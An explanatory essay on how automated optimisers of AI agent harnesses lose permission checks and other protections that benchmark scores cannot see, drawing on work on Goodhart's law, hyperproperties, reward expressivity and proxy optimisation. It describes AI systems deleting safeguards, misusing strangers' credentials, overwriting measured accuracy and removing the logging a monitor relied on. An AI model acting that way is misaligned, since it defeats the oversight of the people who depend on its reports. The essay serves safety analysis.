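# Why automated optimisers remove protections that their benchmark scores cannot measure

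## How an optimiser can lose a protection that nobody meant to remove

An automated optimiser proposes changes to something, scores each changed version and keeps the versions that score better. Engineers use optimisers on compiler settings, program code and, increasingly since 2025, AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by issuing commands and reading the results. The score is usually a speed or the share of problems solved on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks.

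Programs and agents also contain protections, which are parts meant to prevent harm, such as a check that a user may open a file, a rule against deleting records still in use, or a limit on which systems an agent may contact. A protection may add nothing to the score, and it often takes time to run. An optimiser can therefore weaken or delete it while raising the score, even though nobody asked for this and nothing in the search is designed to remove it.

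### The loop of proposing, scoring and accepting

Much of the recent work optimises an agent's harness, the prompts, rules, tools and control code that make a language model an agent. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) concede in *Self-Harness* that no definition of the word is universally accepted, but theirs includes permission policies. A survey by Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), *Code as Agent Harness*, also counts permission boundaries as part of the harness. The protections are therefore in the same text and code that the optimiser edits.

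Self-Harness is a clear example of the loop. A fixed model runs under the current harness on a set of tasks, and an evaluator marks each run as a pass or a fail. The system groups the failures by cause, and the same model uses these groups to propose several small edits, each aimed at one cause. The system tests each edited harness on a held-in set of tasks, whose run records the proposer works from, and on a held-out set, whose records the proposer never receives. It accepts an edit if the pass rate rises on at least one set and falls on neither. It then merges the accepted edits and starts again.

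The acceptance gate is the rule that decides whether a proposed change replaces the current version. Some systems have a looser gate. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent rewrite its own code and added each new version to an archive if it compiled and could still edit a codebase. Versions with higher benchmark scores were more likely to become parents of later ones. Old versions stay in the archive, so a lost check can in principle be recovered, but the search still favours versions that score well.

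Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, write the aim of the search as a constrained maximisation. In slightly simplified notation:

maximise E[*R*] over harnesses *h*, subject to E[*C*] ≤ *B* and *G*(*h*, *h*₀) = 1

Here *R* is 1 when an external verifier passes a run and 0 when it does not. *C* is the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, used in the run, and *B* is the token budget. *G* is the acceptance gate, which compares the candidate with the starting harness *h*₀ and requires that the modified code runs and that results on a separate set of validation tasks do not get worse. A permission check can affect this formula only through the tasks it helps or hinders and the tokens it uses, so if no task tests the check, its only effect is to increase *C*.

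The pass rate in these systems is a proxy, a measurable quantity optimised in place of what people want. Fu and colleagues list the gap between the two among the field's open problems. They call it "oracle adequacy", the question of whether the evaluator captures the intended task or only a narrow stand-in that a machine can execute. Scores can be very narrow. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which measures how well language models improve the harnesses of other agents, the score is the task's own verifier on held-out tasks "and nothing else". The benchmark does restrict the agent under optimisation and log every change to it, but the score doesn't include those precautions, so they cannot influence which version scores best.

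### An invented example

Suppose an agent runs errands in the online accounts of a firm's customers, and its notes hold login details for many of them. Its harness includes a permission check. Before logging in, the agent looks up who owns the login details, and it uses them only if the owner is the customer who made the request. The look-up takes one of the fixed number of steps the agent has for each task. On a benchmark of 100 errands, the agent solves 60. In two of the 40 failures, it runs out of steps just before finishing.

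A proposer that reads the records of those two runs has good reason to suspect the look-up. It submits a harness without the check, and the new version solves 62 tasks, up from 60, so the gate accepts the deletion. The benchmark was designed to measure whether errands get done, so no task contains another user's data and the check never had anything to stop.

Nobody in this example did anything unusual. The two additional errands are real, and the scorer counted them correctly. A stricter gate on the Self-Harness pattern would not have helped if one of the extra errands fell in each half of the benchmark, because the pass rate would have risen on both halves.

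In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) drew on real-life conditions to test agents whose notes held other people's credentials and whose harness contained written rules about whose credentials to use. In a separate simulated operations service, they varied the step budget to control how burdensome the safeguards were. Fu and colleagues warn of the same trade-off, in which a new tool description may save tokens but weaken permission boundaries.

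A deletion can appear to raise the score by chance, because agents vary from run to run. If every task were an independent draw with a 60 per cent chance of success, a deletion that changed nothing would still beat the parent version in about 47 comparisons out of 100. Some loops also prune code that no benchmark run executes, which in this example includes the branch of the permission check that refuses a stranger's login. Shah and Kathrotia recommend tests with deliberately injected faults so that pruning does not remove defensive routines that are rarely needed.

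### Four ways for the score to miss the loss

In the example so far, the check is an **omitted protection**: the score could measure it but does not, because no test case or term in the score covers it. The benchmark's designers could fix that by adding an errand in which the notes contain a stranger's login details, and failing any run that uses them, but they would have to think of it first. A firm with one permission check will probably manage. This is harder for a harness with hundreds of small precautions, some of them added years ago after incidents that nobody now remembers.

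Suppose they do think of it and add one trap task, which the assistant passes with the check and fails without it. The benchmark now has 101 tasks, of which the assistant solves 61 with the check and 62 without it. Deleting the check gains two errands and loses the trap, so the gate accepts the deletion even though the benchmark recorded the misuse. The check has become an **outweighed protection**, one that the score measures but gives too little weight to offset what removing it gains. Two traps would produce a tie at 62, and the gate would reject the deletion if it requires strict improvement. Three would put the checked version ahead by 63 to 62. The outcome depends on the mix of tasks, and probably nobody chose that mix by considering how many finished errands should outweigh one intrusion into a stranger's account.

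Suppose there is still a single trap, but the harness has another safeguard, a written instruction to act only on the requester's own account, which the model follows reliably. Without the permission check, the agent still leaves the stranger's login alone and passes the trap, so the scores are 61 with the check and 63 without. This is a **masked deletion**, the removal of one safeguard while another still blocks the harm, so observed harm barely changes. Giving the trap a hundred times more weight would not protect the check, because both versions pass the trap.

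The deletion does reduce the margin from two to one. The margin is the smallest number of further safeguard deletions after which harm appears. The remaining instruction may also be less reliable than it looks, because when So and colleagues measured such deletions, they found that a rule one model follows dependably may have little effect on another.

The last case is a hypothetical benchmark of errands that work equally well from any customer's account, such as finding out a shop's delivery times. The evaluator records only whether the agent gave the right answer. Two versions of the assistant solve the same 62 tasks. One has a redesigned permission check that adds no steps. The other has no check and logs in with whatever details come first in the notes. Their records are identical, so every formula computed from those records gives them the same score, whatever its weights. Adding more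 errands of the same sort would not separate their scores.

Staying out of strangers' accounts is then an **inexpressible protection**, meaning that no score computed from the recorded test results can reflect it, because a system that has it and one that lacks it leave the same record. Fu and colleagues note that in tasks on graphical interfaces, a scripted checker may miss unsafe actions on the way to an acceptable end state. Adding tasks or increasing penalties does not help unless the evaluator also records something else, such as which account each command touched.

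These situations are hard to tell apart by the gate's score. Deleting the check can produce the same gain of two tasks whether the check is omitted, masked or inexpressible, so the score alone doesn't show what kind of repair the benchmark needs.

### Two kinds of boundary violation

Losing a protection is not in itself a harm, and it may not break any rule. A boundary violation is an action or edit outside what the optimiser or agent was authorised to do or change. Losing the permission check can lead to a boundary violation in two ways.

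In the plainer case, the optimised agent acts beyond its authority. The firm had allowed the optimiser to edit the whole harness, so deleting the check was permitted. Some weeks later, while working for real customers, the agent finds a stranger's login details in its notes and uses them. That use is the breach, and it can happen long after the search has ended, in front of people who never knew there had been a check.

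The optimiser can also break a rule itself by editing something it was not allowed to change. Suppose the firm had told it to leave the permission code alone but had not locked the file. Deleting the check would then be an immediate violation, even if a stranger's data never appeared. The same is true of edits to the system that runs, scores, selects or records the candidates. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) gives the example of a large, mostly harmless change in which two lines overwrite the measured accuracy with a perfect 1.0 before the program saves it.

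Their classification of such edits includes a category for breaches of authorisation and access. The test is whether an action and the resources it reaches stay within the permitted boundary. An auditor must be able to judge this from the observable difference between the system before and after the change, without considering the model's intent or whether the change helped. This convention is right for the permission check because there may be no intent behind its removal.

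Whether an edit oversteps depends on what the operator allowed the optimiser to change, and designers of these systems tend to allow changes to only part of the system. Shah and Kathrotia want grading scripts and logs kept in read-only storage outside the agent's reach. Fu and colleagues would require human approval before any change to permission boundaries or credential handling takes effect. However, locking files does not preserve a protection that the system's owners never recognised as one and left in the editable part.

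### Goodhart's law and specification gaming

This mechanism resembles two older ideas. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once it is optimised. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse "once pressure is placed upon" them for purposes of control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four variants of the Goodhart effect, in which optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act in, gives a more pointed version, in which optimisation amplifies slight differences between what people say they want and what they really want.

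The case of the permission check fits the law. Among assistants that nobody had tuned on the benchmark, those that finished more errands may well have been better overall. Once a search selects only for finished errands, the score can go up by two while the assistant gets worse in a way that no errand tests. But the law also covers many cases that involve no protection, such as an agent that memorises benchmark answers without getting better at the work.

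Specification gaming means scoring well by meeting the literal objective without achieving its purpose. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. It was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it learned to flip the block upside down instead of stacking it. The paper attributes such behaviour to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm, and adds that the faulty assumptions often involve details the designer never thought of.

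This heading could loosely include the deleted check, because the benchmark's designer forgot something there too. The difference is where the points come from. The flipped block collected reward meant only for stacking, so anyone watching would disallow those points, but they would accept the points for the two extra errands. The optimiser can remove the check without exploiting the scorer or even noticing it. A search that tried deletions at random and received only a score for each would also remove the check once it tried that deletion.

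Attacks on the measuring apparatus are even less like accidental removal. Krakovna and colleagues call it reward tampering when a system manipulates the stored representation of its objective. The Darwin Gödel Machine came close to this when, as So and colleagues recount, it removed the logging that its own detector of fabricated output relied on. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) separates two dangers in its statement of risks. An agent that edits its harness may remove safety restrictions written there, or it may bypass the task during evaluation and obtain the answers directly. A scan for cheating addresses the second danger, but it won't flag a run in which the agent did the work honestly under a harness that had lost a check.

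A score of this type can also err in the opposite direction. *Phantom Guardrails* (2026) examines optimisers that add safeguards against failures that never happened. The loops it describes almost always reward the disappearance of observed failures without checking whether the fix was warranted, so an optimiser can add a useless precaution for much the same reason that it can remove a useful one.

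The mechanism has no settled name. "Unrepresentable protection" is not an established term, and it would fit only protections that a score cannot express, not those that a score could express but its designers forgot to test.

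## What a score can and cannot express

In the delivery-times benchmark, the agent scored the same with and without its permission check. Changing the weights could not have separated the two versions, because no weighting can separate versions that match on every measure being weighted.

### The criterion

Let *H* be a system, such as an agent with its harness, and let *O*(*H*) be everything the evaluation records about it, which may be no more than a pass or a fail for each task. The score is some function of that record, *S* = *f*(*O*(*H*)). Suppose two systems *H*₁ and *H*₂ leave the same record, but only *H*₁ has a protection *P*. Then

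*S*(*H*₁) = *f*(*O*(*H*₁)) = *f*(*O*(*H*₂)) = *S*(*H*₂)

and *P* is inexpressible.

The argument holds for any *f*, whether it is a weighted sum, a sum with heavy penalties, or a language model that reads the record and awards a mark. Mahran (2026) proves the same point as a lemma about observers in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, showing that anything an observer computes from its perceptions must be the same for any two cases it cannot tell apart. Applying a threshold to the score doesn't separate such cases either, because equal scores fall on the same side of any threshold. *SIFT* (2026) makes this point about thresholds for detectors that check whether a model's written reasoning is faithful.

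The converse also holds. If any two systems that differ in *P* leave different records, then the record settles whether *P* is present, and some *f* can reward it. Whether a score can express *P* therefore depends on what the evaluation records, and designers can often work this out before running anything. *Beyond Local Accuracy* (2026) audits tests of reasoning in this way, checking whether the observations could identify the quantity of interest even in principle. It treats noise in the estimate as a separate matter, and more tasks of the same sort reduce only the noise. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that, in tests of alignment, more data from the same evaluation regime does not by itself remove the ambiguity.

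Agents vary from run to run, so "the same record" has to mean that the two systems produce each possible record with the same probability.

Removing a check that no task exercises also leaves the record unchanged for now. The benchmark merely omits such a check, because one new task, recorded in the old way, would distinguish the system with the check from the one without it. A single pair of systems is enough to meet the criterion, and the score may still track *P* fairly well across other systems. The pair matters for optimisation if the optimiser's edits can turn one system into the other, and deleting a check is a very small edit.

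### Properties that take two runs to see

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009), a computer security paper, gives a precise account of properties that a single run cannot reveal. It describes a run as a trace, the sequence of states a system passes through. A trace property is a set of permitted traces, and a system satisfies it if all its traces are in the set. Access control is a trace property because it requires each operation to be consistent with the rights of whoever requested it, so one sufficiently detailed log can show a breach. In the invented example, the score was unable to express the permission check only because the evaluator kept the answers and discarded the account names.

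A hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, each represented by the set of all its traces. The classic example is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. It requires that commands from users with high clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance observe. Whether one run is acceptable therefore depends on what the system does in another run, with those commands removed.

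The natural test is to run the system twice, with the same public inputs but a different secret, and compare the public outputs. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that arranges a team meeting and may share only when its user is free or busy. A busy block in the calendar is an ordinary meeting in one run and a confidential job interview in the other. The free slots are identical, but suppose the assistant offers Wednesday in the first run and Thursday in the second. Both slots are free, and neither message mentions an interview. Only the comparison shows that the reason for the busy block affected the offer.

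Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor which examines one run at a time, and never raises a false alarm, detects no violation of this kind. The rule requires that two runs with the same permitted information lead to the same disclosure. A single run always agrees with itself, so flagging it on its own would be a false alarm. A monitor could block every disclosure after the assistant has read the reasons, but this would also stop assistants that were behaving properly. The team then gave nine language models a violation that a solver had constructed. The models almost always approved it when they judged each action separately, and flagged it when they saw both runs together.

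A benchmark that marks each errand on its own would therefore give full marks both to an assistant that keeps secrets and to one that leaks them. It could also favour a change that only narrows what a program does. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing among the three unpredictably. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A narrower version that always outputs the secret bit produces only outputs that the original could have produced, but it reveals the secret every time. Such narrowing never breaks a trace property but can break a hyperproperty. A compiler can also leak a secret if it preserves every output but makes the running time depend on the secret.

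Some hyperproperties are easy to score. Mean response time over all runs is one, and benchmarks routinely compute such averages. Noninterference is harder to score because it requires matched runs that differ only in the secret, and a benchmark designed to measure finished errands does not need them.

### Safeguards that matter only when another one fails

A masked deletion raises a different problem, because the evaluation only tests the harness with the remaining safeguard in place. To find out what was lost, somebody would have to test it with that safeguard removed too.

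If the remaining safeguard worked perfectly, ordinary runs would contain no trace of the loss. Real safeguards occasionally fail, so a large audit may find a little extra harm. So and colleagues calculated how large the audit would have to be, counting a harness as protected if it caused harm in at most 5 per cent of trap tasks. When a deletion leaves the harness protected, an audit of four trap tasks reveals new harm at most 19 per cent of the time. If the deletion causes new harm in 0.8 per cent of runs, an audit needs about 200 paired runs to have an 80 per cent chance of catching it. Telling a harm rate of 0.8 per cent from one of 2.5 per cent takes about 700 runs of each version.

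Even a perfect estimate of the harm rate would not show the safety margin. Two harnesses may both cause harm in 0.8 per cent of runs, although only one of them would still be safe after losing another safeguard.

### Averages that hide a component

An average can erase a difference in the separate results. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) gives a simple example. One system shows a desired property in every test-like situation and never in deployment, while another shows it half the time in both. If the evaluation weights the two settings equally and reports one number, both systems score one half.

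Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, found a less obvious case where the average can favour the worse of two safety checks. They study verifiers, programs or models that score another system's outputs. An output succeeds only if it meets two conditions, *F* and *M*. A component verifier judges only *F*, which might be a hard limit on memory use, but the audit tests that verifier against overall success. The audit measures the AUC, the probability that the verifier ranks a random success above a random failure. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

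Let *q* be the share of failures that satisfy *F* and fail only on *M*. Then

AUC = (1 − *q*) · *A*own + *q* · *A*cross

*A*own measures how well the verifier does its job of ranking successes above outputs that break *F*. *A*cross measures how well it ranks successes above outputs that satisfy *F* but fail on *M*. A perfect checker of *F* gives those two groups the same score, so its *A*cross is 0.5 and its AUC is 1 − *q*/2. As the system producing the outputs learns to satisfy *F*, *q* rises towards 1 and the perfect checker's AUC falls towards 0.5.

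In an engine-design task, training raised the share of successful designs from 2.6 to 9.5 per cent, while the AUC of the feasibility checker fell from 0.80 to 0.51. Direct tests of feasibility on comparable sets of designs still gave values between 0.94 and 0.99, so anyone monitoring the AUC alone would have wrongly concluded that the checker had broken.

Besides understating the checker's quality, the AUC may give no information about it, even when the auditor knows *q* exactly. If *A* is the measured AUC, *A*own can lie anywhere between (*A* − *q*)/(1 − *q*) and *A*/(1 − *q*), within the limits of 0 and 1. This range covers every possible value once *q* is at least as large as both *A* and 1 − *A*. For example, an AUC of 0.53 with *q* at 0.97 is compatible with a checker that ranks every violation correctly and with one that gets every such comparison wrong.

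Audit inversion is the point at which the audit prefers the worse checker. Suppose one verifier is better at its own job by Δown, while a rival is better by Δcross at the unrelated comparison. The audit prefers the rival when

*q* > Δown / (Δown + Δcross)

For one set of engine designs, the learned checker had an *A*own of 0.966 and an *A*cross of 0.519, against 1 and 0.5 for a perfect checker. With these values, the learned checker scores higher than the perfect one when *q* exceeds 0.64, and the actual *q* was 0.97. In the audit, the learned checker scored 0.532 and the perfect one 0.515, so an optimiser that kept the higher score would have discarded the perfect checker. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the learned checker's *A*cross was below 0.5, so the formula allows no inversion, and none occurred. Cieślak and Łubiński made both checks after the fact, using figures already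 published.

They tested the consequences in a separate study with predictions registered in advance. The verifier enforced limits on time, processor cycles and memory for programs that process heart recordings. Retraining it on the overall success of recent outputs reduced its AUC for *F* itself from 1.00 to between 0.52 and 0.91, depending on the setting. When it then selected programs for use, violations rose by 1.1 to 5.5 percentage points. Retraining with correct labels for *F* still seriously damaged the verifier in one of four settings, because the recent outputs contained so few violations to learn from. Mixing in older outputs prevented the damage. Five of the six predictions held, but the prediction that retraining would reliably improve the audit figure failed. The study used one benchmark and small verifiers, so the size of the effect in large language models is unknown.

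Here the loss sometimes comes from *f* and sometimes from the record. If the evaluation stores the reason for each failure, *A*own can be computed separately and a different formula helps. In some of the heart-recording runs, though, training had eliminated violations of *F* from every set of outputs that could be evaluated, so even the complete record contained no evidence about how the verifier would treat one.

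### The limits of reward functions

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. The reward is usually Markov, meaning it is a number that depends only on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state. A policy, or rule for choosing an action in each state, is scored by its expected total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that Markov rewards cannot express some tasks.

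One of their examples has two states, left and right, with the same two actions available in each. A policy is acceptable only if it chooses different actions in the two states. For simplicity, suppose the agent visits each state once, and the actions give rewards of *l*₁ and *l*₂ in the left state and *r*₁ and *r*₂ in the right. The acceptable policies get total rewards of *l*₁ + *r*₂ and *l*₂ + *r*₁, and the unacceptable ones get *l*₁ + *r*₁ and *l*₂ + *r*₂. Both pairs have the same sum, so the acceptable policies cannot both get more reward than the unacceptable ones. A rule that the person who requests a payment must not approve it has the same structure.

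In this case, the limit comes from adding up separate rewards for each action. A log of both actions shows whether they differ, and a score computed from the whole log could reward the difference. In another of their examples, which does meet the criterion above, two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches, so they receive the same total under any reward function. The branch of a permission check that refuses a stranger's login is like that state if no task ever triggers it.

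Inexpressible tasks also occur outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of these sets were inexpressible. They also give an efficient algorithm for deciding whether a task is expressible in a given finite environment.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, examine "modal tasks", which concern what remains possible. Their example is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". The agent must keep this option even if it never uses it. An ordinary reward depends on what the agent does, whereas this instruction also depends on how the environment would respond to actions the agent never takes. For instance, overwriting a file is reversible only if a backup exists.

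When the environment is known, a designer can write an ordinary reward that ranks policies as the modal task does, for example by listing every state from which return is possible. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward does this in all environments, unless the modal condition makes no real difference. Abel and colleagues similarly show that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no one reward works in all of them. A score that rewards reversibility correctly in a test environment may therefore fail to do so in production.

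Skalse and Abate also show that a single Markov reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum. Except in degenerate cases, it cannot express "maximise success among policies that meet a safety threshold". They require the reward to rank all policies correctly, not just make the best one optimal. This standard suits optimisers because they rarely find the best version and have to choose among imperfect ones. Rewards with several components avoid some of these limits. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, shows that they can pick out any non-degenerate set of deterministic policies. An acceptance gate can also apply a safety threshold directly, so these theorems limit reward-based training more than they limit gates.

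### Whether a richer record solves the problem

In principle, an evaluation could express any property of a system's behaviour if it recorded every possible run. Clarkson and Schneider point out that if a system is modelled as the set of its traces, every property of its behaviour is a hyperproperty by definition. Real evaluations record only a small sample of runs, so it is useful to ask what each addition to the record would reveal and what resources it would require.

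Logging more of each run is usually the easiest addition, and it deals with most failures within a single run. Pandey and colleagues distinguish eight classes of authorisation failure. The fullest single-run monitoring they consider covers seven, six exactly and one with some false alarms. No single-run log can reveal the eighth, the calendar leak, without false alarms. In one experiment, an agent took steps that were each permitted but together exceeded its user's consent in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that took the combination into account eliminated the failure.

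Comparing two runs that differ only in a secret can reveal a leak. For a deterministic program, each changed secret requires one additional run. *A temporal logic of security* (2013) describes self-composition, which turns a property of pairs of runs into a property of single runs, effectively by treating two copies of the system as one. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, surveys later methods for checking and monitoring such properties.

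Language-model agents take more runs to test because their outputs vary even when the secret stays the same. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) shows that if changing the secret shifts the output probabilities by ε, detecting the shift takes on the order of 1/ε² runs for each value of the secret. A 10 per cent shift takes roughly a hundred runs, and a 1 per cent shift roughly ten thousand. If the agent can produce the same set of outputs with either value, no finite number of runs gives certainty. Harmless differences in wording also cause false alarms, so the evaluator has to choose which parts of the output to compare and will miss leaks elsewhere. Xu found that asking a monitor to imagine the second run could not replace running it.

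A paired test can also pass a system that it should fail. *One Perturbation Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that changing the input once may not distinguish a system that ignores only what it should from one that ignores everything. An assistant that always offers Monday at nine would pass the interview test. The benchmark also needs pairs in which the free slots change and the offer should change too.

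Ablations, which are runs with a safeguard removed, address masked deletion. One gate that So and colleagues tested removes each remaining safeguard in turn and runs 30 trap tasks each time. With four safeguards, that adds 120 runs for every proposed harness, and it shows only whether the harness can tolerate losing one more safeguard. Testing every combination would require 16 versions of the harness for four safeguards, 1,024 for ten and over a million for twenty. Ablation also works only for safeguards already identified, and the results apply to the model used in the runs.

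For averages, the remedy is to label failures by cause, which takes more labels as the relevant failures become rarer. By the bound that Cieślak and Łubiński derive, about 880 labelled failures are enough to estimate *A*own to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence when *q* is 0.5, rising to about 14,600 when *q* is 0.97. If no output violates *F* any longer, no amount of labelling can help. The evaluator then has to add old or constructed violations in known proportions, so that the accuracy does not depend on how rarely the current system produces them.

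All these additions require somebody to name the property first. For the calendar assistant, this includes deciding exactly what it may disclose to arrange a meeting, which Pandey and colleagues say can take substantial human judgement. The gate must then use the new information, because if its formula still counts only finished errands, it will accept the deletion as before.

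## What optimisation does to whatever the score leaves out

How much a search removes under such a gate depends on whether the things the score leaves out compete with the things it counts. If they do, a simple model predicts that a thorough enough search will reduce the unscored things to their minimum.

### Attributes that share a resource

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe a state of the world by *L* numerical attributes. A person wants more of each one. The person's true utility *U* depends on all *L* attributes, but the proxy that the machine maximises includes only *J* of them, where *J* is smaller than *L*. For the errand-running agent, finished errands would be an included attribute and care over other people's accounts an omitted one.

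The constraint *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 determines which states *s* are feasible. *C* strictly increases with every attribute, so raising one attribute leaves less of a shared resource, such as money, time or the agent's steps, for the others. Each attribute also has a lower bound.

By Theorem 1, if the search converges, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lower bound. The proof is by contradiction. If the search settled on a state where some unmentioned attribute was still above its bound, lowering that attribute slightly would free some of the resource without changing the proxy. Spending the freed resource on a mentioned attribute would then raise the proxy. This violates the model's assumption that the search eventually reaches the highest feasible proxy value.

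This proof holds however important the unmentioned attribute is. If a vital protection and a trivial one both use the resource, both go to their minimum. But the proof requires a thorough search and trades that can be as small as necessary, and edits to a harness often can't be made that small. In the invented example, deleting the look-up saved a step, which raised the score only because two runs had stopped just short of finishing.

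### From early gains to a net loss

Losing every attribute the score leaves out is not necessarily bad overall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that the end state "may not even be suboptimal", because the gains in the attributes the score includes may be worth more than the losses.

A small example shows how gains can turn into losses. Suppose an agent has ten units of effort and spends *x* of them finishing errands and *y* checking whose account it is using, so that *x* + *y* = 10. The first units spent on either activity are worth the most, because the true value is √*x* + √*y*, but the score measures only *x*.

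| Errands (*x*, the score) | Checking (*y*) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The score and the true value both rise from the first row to the second. An engineer who measured both over that range would have good evidence that the proxy works, but not that further optimisation is safe. By the third row, the true value has fallen back to where it began, and the loss from taking the last unit of effort away from checking is 0.84, more than for any earlier unit.

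Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain why true utility rises and then falls using sensitivity, the change in true utility for each unit of resource spent on an attribute. With 2 units of effort on errands and 8 on checking, the sensitivity of errands is 0.35 and that of checking is 0.18, so moving effort to errands raises true utility. The sensitivities are equal at 5 units each. Beyond that point, moving more effort to errands lowers true utility, but the proxy still rewards it.

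Their Theorem 2 gives a condition under which a loss is certain. The condition is that, for every level of utility *u*, the set of states that satisfy the constraint and are worth at least *u* is compact. Here this means roughly that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that violates the constraint or is worth less than *u*. If the condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any chosen level, provided that the lower bound of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. Without compactness, some proxy and some path of optimisation avoid the loss. Compactness holds, for example, when *U* and *C* are both sums of separate terms, every sensitivity shrinks towards zero as its attribute grows, and each further unit of an attribute adds more than some fixed positive amount to *C*.

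In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain the harm. It is too weak because the lower bound on each attribute may limit the damage. Suppose, for example, that the true value is *x* + *y*, the constraint is 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, and neither attribute can be negative. Maximising *x* leads to a point near (4.25, 0), where the true value is about 4.25. That is worse than starting at (3, 3), where the value is 6, but better than starting at (2, 2), where it is 4.

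Compactness is too strong a condition because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound, and a proxy can still do harm under such a function. In the effort example, true value cannot fall below zero, so Theorem 2 guarantees nothing, yet a search from (2, 8) still ends with a loss.

Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance instead. It requires that some unmentioned attribute starts above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that if the search converges, it ends in a worse state than it started in. In the effort example, no state without checking has a true value above 3.16, so the search lowers the true value if it starts anywhere higher than that. But if the agent starts at (1, 1), wasting eight of its ten units, the search raises the true value from 2 to 3.16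 while eliminating all the checking.

Actual Balance holds for a permission check if the operator would rather keep today's agent than have any agent without the check, however many errands it finished. Many operators would prefer to keep today's agent. The theorem still gives no timetable, because it describes the limit of the search, and a real search may stop long before reaching it.

### Two remedies in theory

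Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy is to hold every unmentioned attribute at its starting level. If the proxy gives the mentioned attributes the same value the person would when the others are at those levels, any gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility. The remedy can block improvements, however. At (2, 8), *x* cannot rise while *y* is held at 8, so the agent never reaches the better state at (5, 5). In practice, it is hard to hold constant a large set of attributes that nobody has listed, although penalties for side effects are an attempt at something similar.

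The second remedy is for the person to replace the proxy at regular intervals. This alone guarantees no benefit, because the machine might destroy much of an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain in the proxy. In the worst case, the person can do no better than switch the machine off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient machine, which sacrifices omitted attributes only to increase included ones. Under that assumption, small increases in the proxy also raise true utility if the proxy consists of the *J* attributes with the highest sensitivity. In the effort example, *x* is the right proxy until (5, 5), where the person must stop the search.

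Combining the remedies leads to the best feasible state. Each new proxy consists of the most and least sensitive attributes, and the machine holds the others constant. This result also assumes that returns diminish and costs rise smoothly.

Neth objects that choosing these proxies requires people to measure every attribute and its effect on true utility, and that people use proxies because they cannot do this. Neth makes the weaker suggestion to stop optimising when things seem to be getting worse overall. That may work for public policy, where people notice the results. It would work badly for the permission check, because nothing would seem worse until a stranger's login details turned up in the agent's notes.

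### Scores that mention everything but weigh it wrongly

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that include every attribute people value and still go wrong. Its "tradeoff proxy" rises with each of these attributes but may exchange one for another at a different rate than people would.

The result concerns the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. When the attributes are bounded, some tradeoff proxy leads to an outcome worth *η* or less exactly when the frontier contains a point worth *η* or less. Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that buys ingredients and cooks for a restaurant. The agent has accurate data on meals served and customer satisfaction, and its proxy rises with both, but the proxy can still be highest when the agent completely sacrifices satisfaction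 to serve more meals.

In the effort example, every point with *x* + *y* = 10 is on the frontier. The score 1.01*x* + *y* counts checking at almost the same rate as errands, but along the frontier it equals 10 + 0.01*x*, so its maximum is at (10, 0), where no checking remains. The score 2√*x* + √*y* gives errands twice the proper weight, but its maximum is at (8, 2), where the true value is only 0.23 below its best. A score with diminishing returns can therefore still work well when its weights are far off, while a linear score can fail when they are only slightly off.

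A benchmark's pass rate adds up tasks with fixed weights, so it can behave like the linear score unless extra effort on errands solves fewer and fewer tasks. When it does behave that way, gains on errands can outweigh a protection even though the benchmark includes a trap for it.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a similar error in tasks that unfold over time. An instrumental goal is useful only as a step towards a final goal. In the paper's example, even a small proxy reward for reaching the instrumental goal can make it optimal for the agent to stay there indefinitely. Moving on to the final goal earns a larger immediate reward, but the agent must then spend a long time elsewhere, which lowers its average reward.

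Cross and colleagues also consider proxies that are right about nearly every state. In their example, two trains at a junction can each go straight or turn, and they crash if both turn. A proxy can match the human ranking in three of the four states but give the crash the highest score, so optimisation leads to the crash. In general, if people regard no state as perfect, one wrong value is enough to make the worst state score highest. With 20 two-way switches there are more than a million states, so a proxy could be right about over 99.999 per cent of them and still give the worst one the highest score.

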